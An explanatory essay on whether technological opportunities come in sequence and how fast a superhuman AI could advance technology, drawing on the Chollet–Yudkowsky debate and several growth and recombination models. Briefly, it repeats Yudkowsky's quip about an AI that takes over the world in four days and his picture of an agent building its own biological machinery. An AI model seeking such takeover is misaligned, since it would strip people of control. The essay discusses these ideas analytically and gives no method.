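# Are technological opportunities taken only one at a time, and could a faster intelligence run through them much sooner?

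## The argument and the reply

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn, so that capability rises very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines and would leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good's definition and links it to the current debate over recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems improving AI.

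How fast the rest of technology would then change depends on what opportunities such machines would find. A technological opportunity is an advance that somebody could make now with the available knowledge, tools and materials. Perhaps people have missed a large number of these, and a much better mind could start on many of them at once. Or perhaps opportunities turn up one at a time, each opened by the advance before it. Even then, a faster intelligence might run through them much sooner than people would, unless something other than thinking limits the pace.

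The question in that form comes from an exchange in 2017. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since the 1990s, answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He goes through the essay passage by passage and disputes most of it. He discusses opportunities in four sentences, all of them questions.

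### What Chollet argued

Chollet's target was the "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term from 1998 for a first system slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which designs a better system, and so on. Chollet thought this story put intelligence in the wrong place. A brain solves problems only as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and other people, so improving the brain alone should do about as much good as speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and leaving everything else as it was. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

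1. What a mind can do depends on its situation as well as on its brain.
2. People with exceptional brains do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances.
3. Nothing suggests that people's surroundings now offer more than their brains can make use of.
4. So the surroundings set the limit, and a better brain in the same surroundings would change little.

To support the claim about situation, Chollet cited children who grew up without human contact and never acquired language, and asked how a human brain would cope in an octopus's body. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem from computer science, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns, unlike the one we live in.

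Yudkowsky illustrated the point with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession is a way to guess the next flip of a coin whose bias is unknown. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is 1/6. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, a fixed guess of 73% does only slightly better than Laplace's rule, which gets close within a couple of hundred flips. The rule works just as well on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the fixed guess does very badly. A person can go further than the rule and notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. So some ways of learning are more general than others in any world with regularities, and the theorem gives no reason to think that human beings have the most general one. Chollet is still right that a mind needs some experience of a new situation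 before it can do well there. Yudkowsky grants this, but adds that the experience needed might be three days or three decades, and that no theorem settles which.

People with very high IQs lead fairly normal lives. They do not take over the world and, by Chollet's account, they do not solve the major outstanding problems either. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who criticized the essay, replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Yudkowsky objects that human brains are small variations on one design. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Comparing the cleverest people with the rest therefore gives little information about minds far outside the human range, just as a survey of gifted chimpanzees would not have predicted a Moon landing. This objection seems right, but it only removes a reason to expect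 little from a superhuman mind and does not give a reason to expect a lot.

Chollet reached the remaining premise, about surroundings, by comparing the present with prehistory. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words, no reading or writing, and few challenging problems. Most people today have somewhat better surroundings, Chollet wrote, but "there is no indication that our environmental opportunities currently outpace our cognitive potential". Near the end of the essay he said more bluntly that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

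In the passage about prehistory, Chollet used "environmental opportunities" to mean the language, knowledge and challenges that allow a mind to develop. Yudkowsky took the phrase to cover advances in technology as well. That is a fair reading, because Chollet went on to apply the same idea to AI research, where he said that brains had never been a significant bottleneck, and a claim just about how minds develop could not support that. But Chollet said only that there was "no indication" of unused opportunities, and Yudkowsky replied to the stronger claim that there were none.

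### Yudkowsky's dilemma

Yudkowsky argued, in effect, that if people had already taken every opportunity their surroundings offer, technology would be no more advanced in a hundred years than it is today. Hardly anyone believes that, and Chollet does not, since he expects civilization to produce superhuman AI eventually. Another possibility is that opportunities "can only be taken in sequence, one after another", and today's technology offers only today's advances. In that case, Yudkowsky asked, "why couldn't a more powerful intelligence run through them much faster," building up the later opportunities as it went?

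Yudkowsky suggests on Chollet's behalf that opportunities come in sequence, which Chollet never says himself. Presumably he does so because the idea lets Chollet keep claiming both that people are not leaving much unused and that civilization keeps advancing.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, which he uses for a different purpose, shows how people could take every available opportunity and still make progress later. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The air conditioner became a technological opportunity only after other people had worked out the physics and learned to build compressors. Engineers in 1517 could have taken every opportunity open to them and still have had centuries of progress ahead. Using up today's opportunities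 therefore leads to a standstill only if no new ones appear. Chollet can escape that half of the dilemma quite easily, so the argument depends mainly on the other half, about speed.

Yudkowsky is right that if step 40 has to come after step 39, that puts no minimum on how long step 39 takes. Suppose there are a hundred advances, each of which depends on the one before and takes people a year, so the whole chain takes a century. If the work is all thinking, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes in about five weeks. But suppose each year consists of nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for things that faster thinking does not speed up, such as growing cells or building a factory. The thinking then shrinks to under seven hours a step, and the chain takes about twenty-five years. With three months of thinking and nine of waiting, it takes about seventy-five. These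 numbers are invented, but they show that even when the order of the steps stays the same, the total time depends heavily on how much of each step is waiting, which neither writer measured.

Chollet would have to answer that most of each step is waiting, in a broad sense. He does say that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Yudkowsky replies that clever agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stall for lack of wheat in the year 1200. But people took centuries to find those ways, so the example shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but not how quickly. He also imagines an agent that could design proteins to order, build its own biological machinery, and no longer need most of what the human economy produces. That is a conjecture about the point in dispute, since someone or something would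 have to make and test the proteins, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how long that would take.

He also does not expect progress to speed up as much as thinking does. He guesses that AI researchers running a thousand times faster might speed up their field only fiftyfold. He says at the outset that he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

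"A more powerful intelligence" could mean several things, and Yudkowsky tends not to distinguish them. In the MIRI reply he imagines a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster and surpasses every human talent. Elsewhere in the reply he says it matters little whether one pictures a hundred agents or a single one, provided that they behave coherently, but the difference matters a good deal for a question about sequences.

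More minds, whether researchers or copies of an AI system, can work at the same time, so they are most useful when there are many separate things to do. If each advance has to wait for the one before it, extra minds can only help within a step, for instance by trying several approaches to the same problem at once. Faster minds have the same thoughts in less time, so they shorten the thinking in every step but not the waiting. Better minds have thoughts that the others would not have had however long they worked. A better mind might see that one well-chosen experiment could replace ten, or that a different route skips a step, and so it could cut waiting time as well.

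Yudkowsky gives a good example of how poorly numbers can substitute for quality. In the game *Kasparov versus the World*, Garry Kasparov played alone and beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes this to how slowly people exchange thoughts through speech. It is a single game, and most research is easier to divide up than a chess move, but it is a reason not to estimate a group's ability by adding up the abilities of its members.

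### What Chollet has said since

Some years after the essay, Chollet came close to answering Yudkowsky's question directly. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, a clip from an interview with Lex Fridman around 2019, he says that "you can absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but he doubts that the acceleration lasts. He compares it to a device that measures its own acceleration and fires its engine harder in proportion. Air resistance keeps the device from reaching infinite speed, and without air some other limit would take over. He sees the same thing in science, where researchers spend more effort keeping up with one another, newcomers have more to learn, and equipment costs more because scientists have already run the easier experiments. He calls this an intuition and says he is not trying to prove anything.

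That position is more moderate than the title of the 2017 essay suggests, and more useful because it focuses the argument on particular obstacles. Some of these seem specific to humans. A newcomer to quantum mechanics needs years to absorb the field, as Chollet says, but software that has learned it once can be copied. Copying the software would not, however, supply more expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators.

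By 2025 Chollet was trying to build the kind of system whose effects he had played down. He and Mike Knoop had founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle any intellectual problem a person can. In a talk that year, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, and presented the laboratory as a way to accelerate science. In *Ndea*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founders state a more ambitious aim of "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime" through "a factory for rapid scientific advancement".

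This is hard to reconcile with the view that brains are not the bottleneck. If surroundings alone held science back, there would be little reason to expect unprecedented progress from a laboratory that makes artificial minds. Mission statements exist partly to attract money and staff, so the wording is only limited evidence of Chollet's views. He also said in 2017 that AI systems would contribute to civilization as earlier tools had, and progress can be faster than ever before without being explosive. But he now seems to expect much more from added intelligence than the essay allowed for.

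In March 2026 Chollet returned to the subject in a series of posts on X, which the economist Noah Smith quotes at length in the newsletter Noahpinion. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He did not define the ratio there, but in his earlier work on measuring intelligence it is roughly how much skill a mind gets from a given amount of experience. The bound is the ratio's best possible value. He compares raising the ratio to making a ball rounder, where further polishing hardly shows once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound. Machines will also think faster than people, keep more in mind at once and forget nothing, but he believes people can get most of these advantages by using "externalized cognitive tools".

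Most of Chollet's argument is about better minds rather than faster ones. Even if he is right that no mind could learn much more from the same evidence than a clever person does, a mind that was no better but a thousand times faster would still get through the thinking part of a chain of dependent steps a thousand times sooner. His case against a speedup therefore depends almost entirely on his remark about tools, which is weak when applied to speed. A computer gives a person very fast arithmetic and search, but at every step in the chain the person still reads the results and decides what to do next at human speed.

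Smith has a different objection. People who work in a group have to put what they notice into words, so patterns too diffuse to explain don't get passed on. Language may be an example. Linguists never wrote down its rules well enough for a machine to use, yet AI systems now produce it fluently. Smith suspects that other parts of nature have similar regularities, which he calls "cloud laws", and that AI could exploit them where no group of people with ordinary computers could. If so, there are opportunities that human beings cannot reach at any speed. He presents this as a possibility and gives no example other than language.

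### Four questions

Chollet and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about several things at once, and somebody could side with one of them on some points and the other on the rest. It helps to ask separately:

- Is there a stock of opportunities that nobody has taken?
- Do people have to take them in a particular order?
- What sets the time that each step takes?
- Does the supply run out, or do new advances renew it?

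In an interview with the AI Podcast, Chollet describes research as something like a market. If people invest less in it, easier discoveries become available, and somebody steps in to make them. This suggests that easy opportunities do not remain untaken for long. Yudkowsky thinks that people are "mostly just doing science wrong", which, if true, would leave plenty of easy opportunities untaken, but he does not argue for this view in the reply.

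Whether the number of researchers or their speed matters more depends on how strictly technological opportunities must be taken in order. If many opportunities are available and can be taken in any order, a million ordinary researchers could transform technology without any of them being fast or brilliant. The stricter the order, the more progress depends on how quickly someone can finish a single step.

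Smith's account of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and electronics, shows why it is so hard to judge the time per step by reasoning alone. Separating these metals cheaply takes a great many small chemical tricks, and Smith writes in Noahpinion that Chinese refiners have spent four decades accumulating them. He thinks AI could speed up this learning a lot by taking in data from sensors and smart glasses all over a plant and suggesting one small change after another. Some of the forty years surely went on people failing to notice things or failing to tell each other. But some went on running the plant to see what happened, and a faster intelligence would have to do that too. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who says, "The limit is contact with reality." Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but does not produce new ones.

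Whether opportunities are renewed matters because a faster intelligence would use up a fixed supply sooner. Chollet believes that each field gets harder as it matures. In information theory, he says, later researchers have to work harder for smaller discoveries than the first ones did. He uses this to explain why, as he sees it, scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists keeps growing. Yudkowsky accepts that the supply of new physics may be finite and running low. He denies that we can infer much about technology from this, because what people can build today is still far short of what known physics and biochemistry permit.

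## Why some discoveries have to wait for others

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh. The obvious answer is time. As an economic resource, he wrote, time is "the ability for events to happen one after another". Engineers could not have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed other people to have already discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky called this "serial causal depth", which for an invention is the number of steps that have to happen in a row because each needs the result of the one before.

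A computer can perform far more steps in a row than a brain can in the same time. A human neuron fires about a hundred times a second at most, so anything a person does in one second involves at most a hundred steps in a row, even with billions of neurons working side by side. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, their conversation would now be about 10^12 remarks long. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a computer processor of 2013 performed about 10^14 operations in a day. A multiplication is a much smaller step than a remark, so the comparison doesn't mean that a processor can out-think humanity in a day. But it does mean that a computer can get through a long sequence of steps quickly, as long as every step is computation.

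Yudkowsky took the chipmaker Intel as a sign that much research is sequential. Intel could have doubled its research staff, though not easily, to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast, but it had not. He inferred that the company expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that would build on current ones. If it had faced many discoveries that were all within reach, twice as many people could have made them in half the time. The inference is plausible but loose. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made outside the company.

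### The shortest time a project can take

Computer scientists who divide a program among many processors use a simple bound that applies to any project. Let W be the total amount of work, measured as the time one worker would need to do all of it, and let p be the number of equally fast workers. Even with a perfect division of labor, they need at least W/p. Let D be the length of the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each depends on the one before. However many workers there are, they need at least D as well. So the time T satisfies

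T ≥ max(W/p, D)

A project with 120 worker-months of work, whose longest chain of dependent tasks takes 10 months, needs at least 30 months with four workers and at least 10 with twelve. Twelve thousand workers would still need at least 10. These minimums are fairly close to what is achievable, because a team that never leaves anyone idle while a task is ready will finish within W/p + D, the total work divided by the number of workers, plus the length of the longest chain. That assumes the team knows all the tasks beforehand and loses no time communicating, which is reasonable for a computer program but optimistic for research.

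Extra workers reduce W/p and leave D alone. Faster workers reduce both, except for any part of D that is waiting time. If a chain has n dependent steps, each with an amount of thinking a and an amount of waiting w, and the thinking goes s times faster than a person's, then

T = n × (a/s + w)

If ten steps must be taken one after another, and each requires nine months of thinking and three months of waiting, people need ten years to complete them. The table shows how several changes would affect that total.

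| What changes | Total time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 3 years 3 months |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | about 2.5 years |
| Waiting halved, thinking at human speed | 8 years 9 months |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, waiting halved | about 15 months |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, half the steps skipped | about 15 months |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster, waiting halved, half the steps skipped | about 7.5 months |

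However fast the thinking, the unaltered chain takes at least two and a half years. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part originally took. Most of the benefit comes early. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed saves almost seven years, and a further hundredfold increase saves nine months.

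Reducing the waiting time becomes more valuable as thinking gets faster. Halving it shortens the total by an eighth for people and by half for the fast thinker. Yudkowsky argues that there has been little reason to build very fast instruments for researchers with slow brains, but that once instruments limit the pace of research, a sensible agent would put most of its effort into improving them. He also gives the counterargument that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, and he compares this to the delayed neutrons that keep a nuclear reactor from running away.

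Researchers can wait less even without better instruments. Suppose the three months consist of three one-month experiments, each chosen after seeing the last result. A laboratory with enough equipment could run every plausible version at once and finish in one month, though many of the experiments would turn out to be unnecessary. Or the researchers could think harder about what the first result implies and find that they don't need the other two. Yudkowsky expects a lot from this second approach. He pictures a civilization in a locked box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from its data and planning the quickest route to better tools. He has such an AI complain that it took over the world in four days but had to wait "twenty thousand subjective years" for its proteins to arrive. For people outside the box, only the four days matter, and the joke depends on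 the assumption that the AI mainly has to wait for mail-order proteins.

Yudkowsky offers a rough indication of how much of research is waiting. Most laboratories close overnight so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, not equipment, set the pace there. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their machines. But cells may still be growing in a closed laboratory's incubators, so thinking may not be the main constraint even where laboratories close overnight.

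### The adjacent possible

Technology branches, which makes it harder to calculate with than a chain of ten steps. One discovery may need several earlier ones and may open several more. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman called this structure the "adjacent possible". In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he defined it for chemistry as the set of new molecules that can form out of existing ones. In Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), he specified that they must be a single reaction away. He estimated that the Earth had a few hundred kinds of organic molecule before life and perhaps a trillion or more today. Each new molecule can react with the old ones, so more molecules become possible as new ones form. In the same way, new tools make further tools possible. This creation of new opportunities by earlier advances is called replenishment.

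Marina Cortês and three colleagues, Kauffman among them, studied an equation that counts the possibilities. In Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, M is the number of objects that exist at one step, and the number at the next step is

M(next) = M × (1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M, i)

Here μ is the fraction of objects that drop out of use, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M. The sum runs over combinations of two objects, three objects and so on up to all M, and αᵢ is the share of combinations of i objects that yield something new. If every combination works and nothing drops out, 2 objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

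With realistic success rates, the number of objects hardly grows for most of the time before it explodes. Starting from two objects, the explosion takes 85 steps if one combination in a hundred works, and 7,800 if one in ten thousand works. It happens because a new object can replace an old one in any earlier combination, which at least doubles the options. Each wait for a new object is therefore at most half as long as the one before, so the waits add up to a finite total. If old objects drop out faster than a critical rate, the collection dwindles to nothing. Below that rate, losses only delay the explosion. In the 85-step case, a loss rate within a fifth of one percent of the critical value delays it to step 504.

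Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this type to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have been combining and modifying earlier goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was bound to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. That may be so, but a flat line of adjustable length followed by a steep rise will fit many histories. The equation also leaves out inventors. It allows 127 objects to become 10^38 in a single step, without accounting for who tries the combinations. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions can be generated and tested, but they leave it for later work. As it stands, the equation describes the supply of opportunities, which it implies never runs out, but not how long each step takes.

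Kauffman's own ideas are less favorable to a fast intelligence. *The Adjacent Possible* (Kauffman, 2003) argues that nobody can list in advance what will become possible. The Romans built machines to throw heavy rocks, but they had no notion of a cruise missile. If he is right, nobody can plan the whole critical path of technology before starting, as builders can for a bridge. Even a fast intelligence would have to take some steps to find out what the later ones are.

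Kauffman also proposed, as a candidate law, that the biosphere advances into the adjacent possible at the fastest average rate it can sustain. He suggested that going faster might destroy its internal organization, and thought something similar might hold for technology. This proposal comes closer than any of the other theories to Chollet's view that there is no stock of unused opportunities, since a system already moving as fast as it can has no spare capacity for a better mind to use. But Kauffman called himself "very unsure" about the law, and it would leave open whether a civilization with faster minds could sustain a faster rate.

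### Circuits built from simpler circuits

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated how new technologies are built from earlier ones. The technologies are logic circuits, which turn ones and zeros into other ones and zeros by a fixed rule. The simulation starts with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs zero only when both of its inputs are one. At each step, the computer wires together up to twelve randomly chosen components and compares the results with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. If a new circuit comes closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or does the same job with fewer components, the computer keeps it, and later circuits can use it as a single component.

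A circuit with n inputs and m outputs can compute any of (2^m)^(2^n) different functions. For an 8-bit adder, which has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions, and only one adds correctly. Random wiring would have essentially no chance of finding it. Yet in one version of the experiment the computer built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps, because it had built and kept simpler circuits along the way.

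Arthur and Polak then removed one of the simpler goals, the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carried digit and is the natural building block for adding longer numbers. Without that goal, the computer failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from Arthur's book on technology, describes how progress came in bursts when the full adder was included. Little happened for long stretches, until a full adder appeared after perhaps 32,000 steps and adders for two, three and four bits followed fairly quickly.

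Different runs produced the same simple circuits in different orders, and occasionally the 2-bit adder appeared before the full adder, because partial progress toward one also helped with the other. So even when every invention depends on earlier components, more than one sequence of steps can lead to the same invention, and some sequences are shorter.

The experiment combines two reasons why one invention may have to wait for another. A complicated circuit physically contains simpler ones, as a radio contains amplifiers. The random search also needed the simpler circuits as hints, because it never got near the target without a partial success to build on. An engineer doesn't need these hints, since designing efficient circuits for a given function is a solved problem, as Arthur and Polak acknowledge. Given a description of what an 8-bit adder should do, an engineer can draw one, including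 its full adders, without waiting for each part to prove useful by itself. Most of the need to make discoveries in sequence in the simulation comes from its search method, and a better mind can remove much of that need by reasoning about the design.

Arthur extends the argument about hints to the economy. He suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and people who wanted radio communication. In a market, a stepping stone such as radio usually has to pay for itself, so its builders have to wait until someone wants it. An intelligence that knew what the stepping stone would lead to could build it without waiting for demand. But this is easier to know for circuits, whose behavior follows exactly from their wiring, than for medicine, where nobody can reliably calculate what a new molecule will do in a patient.

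The choice of goals also mattered a great deal. When Arthur and Polak gave the computer a short list of goals relevant to addition, and introduced the harder ones after it had met the easier ones, it reached the 8-bit adder in those 64,000 steps. With a long and varied list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder, although the computer ran at the same speed. However, the narrow list produced a smaller library of components for other purposes.

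The simulation is ambiguous about whether technological opportunities run out. Its list of needs never changes, so the opportunities would eventually run out, but some of the harder needs were still unmet when the runs ended. Arthur and Polak point out that in the real world, new technologies create new needs. When they replaced the intermediate goals with random functions of the same size, the search did worse. Intermediate goals help when complicated things repeat the patterns of simpler ones. A field without such patterns might offer few new opportunities, however many discoveries people made in it.

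### More combinations than anyone can test

The counting equation leaves out the cost of trying things, which the economist Martin Weitzman added in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In that paper, new ideas come from crossing old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in our ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

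*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, by the economist Matt Clancy, illustrates the mechanism with numbers. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950. If one pair in a hundred produces something viable, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The stock of 149 ideas then contains 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and testing those yields 61 more ideas. The number of untested pairs passes a million by the fifth round and 150 million by the sixth.

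Now suppose each test costs a million dollars. The entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. Until the fifth round, the country could afford to test every pair, and the number of ideas limited progress. In the sixth it could not come close, and from then on the limit is the budget. In symbols, with R for the research budget, c for the cost of a test and v for the share of pairs that are viable,

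new ideas per round = v × min(untested pairs, R/c)

Once R/c is smaller than the number of possible pairs, extra pairs make no difference. Growth settles at a steady rate because each new technology brings in some income, part of which pays for more research. That fits the past hundred years better than explosive growth does, since income per person grew at a remarkably constant rate.

Weitzman's model bears on Chollet's claim that there is "no indication" of opportunities beyond what our minds can use. In the model, a growing economy always ends up with far more possible ideas than it can examine. If that describes the world, there are untaken opportunities, and somebody who could process ideas faster would make faster progress. But Weitzman's "processing" includes everything it takes to turn a possible idea into a working one. Clancy mentions Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried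 thousands of materials for the light bulb filament. A faster Edison would have chosen the materials sooner but would still have had to test each one in a bulb. Laboratories, materials and money belong to what Chollet calls the environment, so he could accept the model and say it supports him.

He could also point out that an untested combination isn't yet an opportunity. Most combinations are useless, and the economist George Akerlof is supposed to have asked at a seminar whether most of them weren't "like chicken ice cream". The result depends on v, the share of combinations that are viable, which Weitzman has to assume stays constant to get steady growth. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine as they pile up and progress depends on them heavily enough, but it can accelerate without limit if they become easier to combine. Weitzman sets out the conditions for each case, but we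 can't tell from them which case we are in.

### The best of many recipes

In Clancy's version of Weitzman's model an idea is either useful or not, and a light bulb counts for no more than a candle. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model in which some ideas are better than others and people use only the best. In Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, an idea is a recipe made from a set of ingredients. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are

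K = 2^N

recipes. Each has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution. What matters is how good the best of the K recipes is, and how that best value rises as researchers add ingredients.

After K random draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The hundredth day of temperature readings, for example, has a one in a hundred chance of being the hottest yet. How much better the new record will be depends on the distribution's tail, or how quickly very good results become rare. They become rare very quickly in a thin tail, such as that of a normal distribution (a bell curve). If productivity follows this distribution, one recipe in two beats a productivity of 0 and about one in six beats 1. Clancy calculates that researchers have to try more than three million recipes, on average, to beat 5.

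Suppose the chance that a recipe has a productivity above x is e^(−x), which is another thin tail. The best of K recipes then has a productivity of roughly the natural logarithm of K. Since N ingredients make K = 2^N recipes, that is about 0.69 × N. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, and the best has a productivity of about 7. Twenty make about a million, with a best of about 14, and forty make about a trillion, with a best of about 28. Doubling the ingredients from twenty to forty therefore multiplies the number of recipes by a million but only doubles the best productivity. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does productivity, because the exponential growth in recipes with each added ingredient offsets the exponentially falling chance of finding a better one.

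Other tails give different rates of improvement. If the chance of beating x falls as e^(−x^θ), where a larger θ means a thinner tail, the best recipe improves at the growth rate of the ingredients divided by θ. For a normal distribution, that is half the growth rate of the ingredients. The Gompertz distribution has a still thinner tail, and the best recipe then improves by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The lognormal has a slightly thicker tail than the normal, and growth keeps accelerating. Some distributions have a maximum, as the amount of light a lamp can give per unit of electricity surely does. The best recipe then approaches that maximum, and progress of that sort ends. The same rule for combining ingredients can therefore lead to exhaustion, steady growth or explosive growth, depending on a tail that nobody has measured directly.

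Jones proposes an indirect test. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, the distribution of ideas has a thick tail, meaning very good ideas are less rare, and a constant flow of valuable new ideas is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model the ideas are smaller improvements, so the flow has to increase. Counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which favors Jones's model. This evidence is fairly weak, because people also file more patents and publish more papers when the rewards go up.

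Jones also builds the order of discovery into the model. He writes that it would have been inconceivable for anyone to discover the smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors. The smartphone is a recipe, and those are among its ingredients. The set of possible technologies doesn't change over time, but people can discover only the recipes whose ingredients they already have.

Jones's arithmetic depends on the generous assumption that researchers who add one ingredient learn how productive every recipe containing it is. The twenty-first ingredient adds about a million recipes, and the hundred-and-first adds about 10^30, more than any laboratory could test. Clancy points out that if testing each recipe used resources, as in Weitzman's model, the number tested could grow no faster than the economy's resources. Progress would then slow if the distribution of recipe productivity had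 a thin tail.

Clancy interprets Jones as describing research in two stages, where people first sort through the possibilities at no cost and then spend money only on the promising ones. He compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations never came to mind. How much a better intelligence could do depends heavily on whether such sorting is possible. If a mind can tell good recipes from bad ones without trying them, it can draw on the huge stock of combinations. Otherwise, it is limited by how many experiments it can run and how fast, and most of the stock is out of reach.

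By Clancy's account, Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl argue that even a very good AI would eventually face too many combinations of ideas to search efficiently, so any acceleration must end, though progress never stops in their model. Only 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But the number of combinations doesn't determine how hard it is to find the good ones. An engineer can design an 8-bit adder without searching through all 10^177,554 possible functions. And according to Jones, Agrawal and his colleagues assume that the benefit of additional combinations fades to nothing in order to prevent explosive growth, so their model can't be evidence that the benefit does fade.

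### One-time gains

According to VoxEU, the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen, among others, think technological progress is slowing because the inventions that did most for living standards in the twentieth century were the easy ones, and people have already made them. A city can introduce running water or electric light only once, for example. The writer Jason Crawford replies in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that particular areas of innovation may well slow down, but that people have historically kept finding new ones. Both views could be right about different things, since each field may have a limited supply of discoveries while the number of fields keeps growing.

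Yudkowsky considers a version of the argument that applies to minds. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, which looks like a huge return on a somewhat better brain. But there are also many more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can pass on what they learn, so knowledge accumulates over generations. The ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold that our ancestors crossed, and so may the ability to think in abstractions at all. If those two thresholds account for most of the difference, there is no reason to expect an AI with a better brain to get as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

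His reply is that "all gains from optimization are one-time", since nobody can invent the steam engine twice either, but the gains have kept coming. Expecting them to stop now would require some special reason. He also doubts that humans are far past the thresholds they have crossed. People share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while an AI could copy a complete skill from one machine to another. The printing press improved on writing, and the returns to civilization that followed seem to have been larger than those from writing itself, which is odd if writing had already brought most of the benefit.

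But he takes the opposing argument further than most of its supporters do. Going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might be worth more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. In that case, a thousand perfectly connected minds might still lose to a hundred million poorly connected ones. He does not think growth records can easily settle this.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who believes that progress is about to stop, but a weak one to the view that later gains will be smaller. An endless series of one-time gains can still add up to very little. For example, if each is half the size of the one before, together they never exceed twice the first. If gains shrink like this, a faster intelligence would make most of the worthwhile advances early and then use its speed on improvements that hardly matter.

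## More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

Economists who study growth seldom model individual steps or opportunities. They ask how much faster technology improves when more people work on it. Many of them use an equation from Charles Jones, the economist who modeled ideas as recipes, in an earlier paper called *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In one common notation it reads

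dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, for instance how much a given amount of labor and machinery can produce, and dA/dt is how much that level rises in a year. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually assume λ is lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to spend time coordinating. They call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

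The exponent β (beta) describes how research changes as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is positive, the same number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year. This is the fishing-out effect, in which people find the easier ideas first and have to work harder for the rest. Earlier discoveries also supply tools and knowledge that help with later ones, so β is the net result of both effects.

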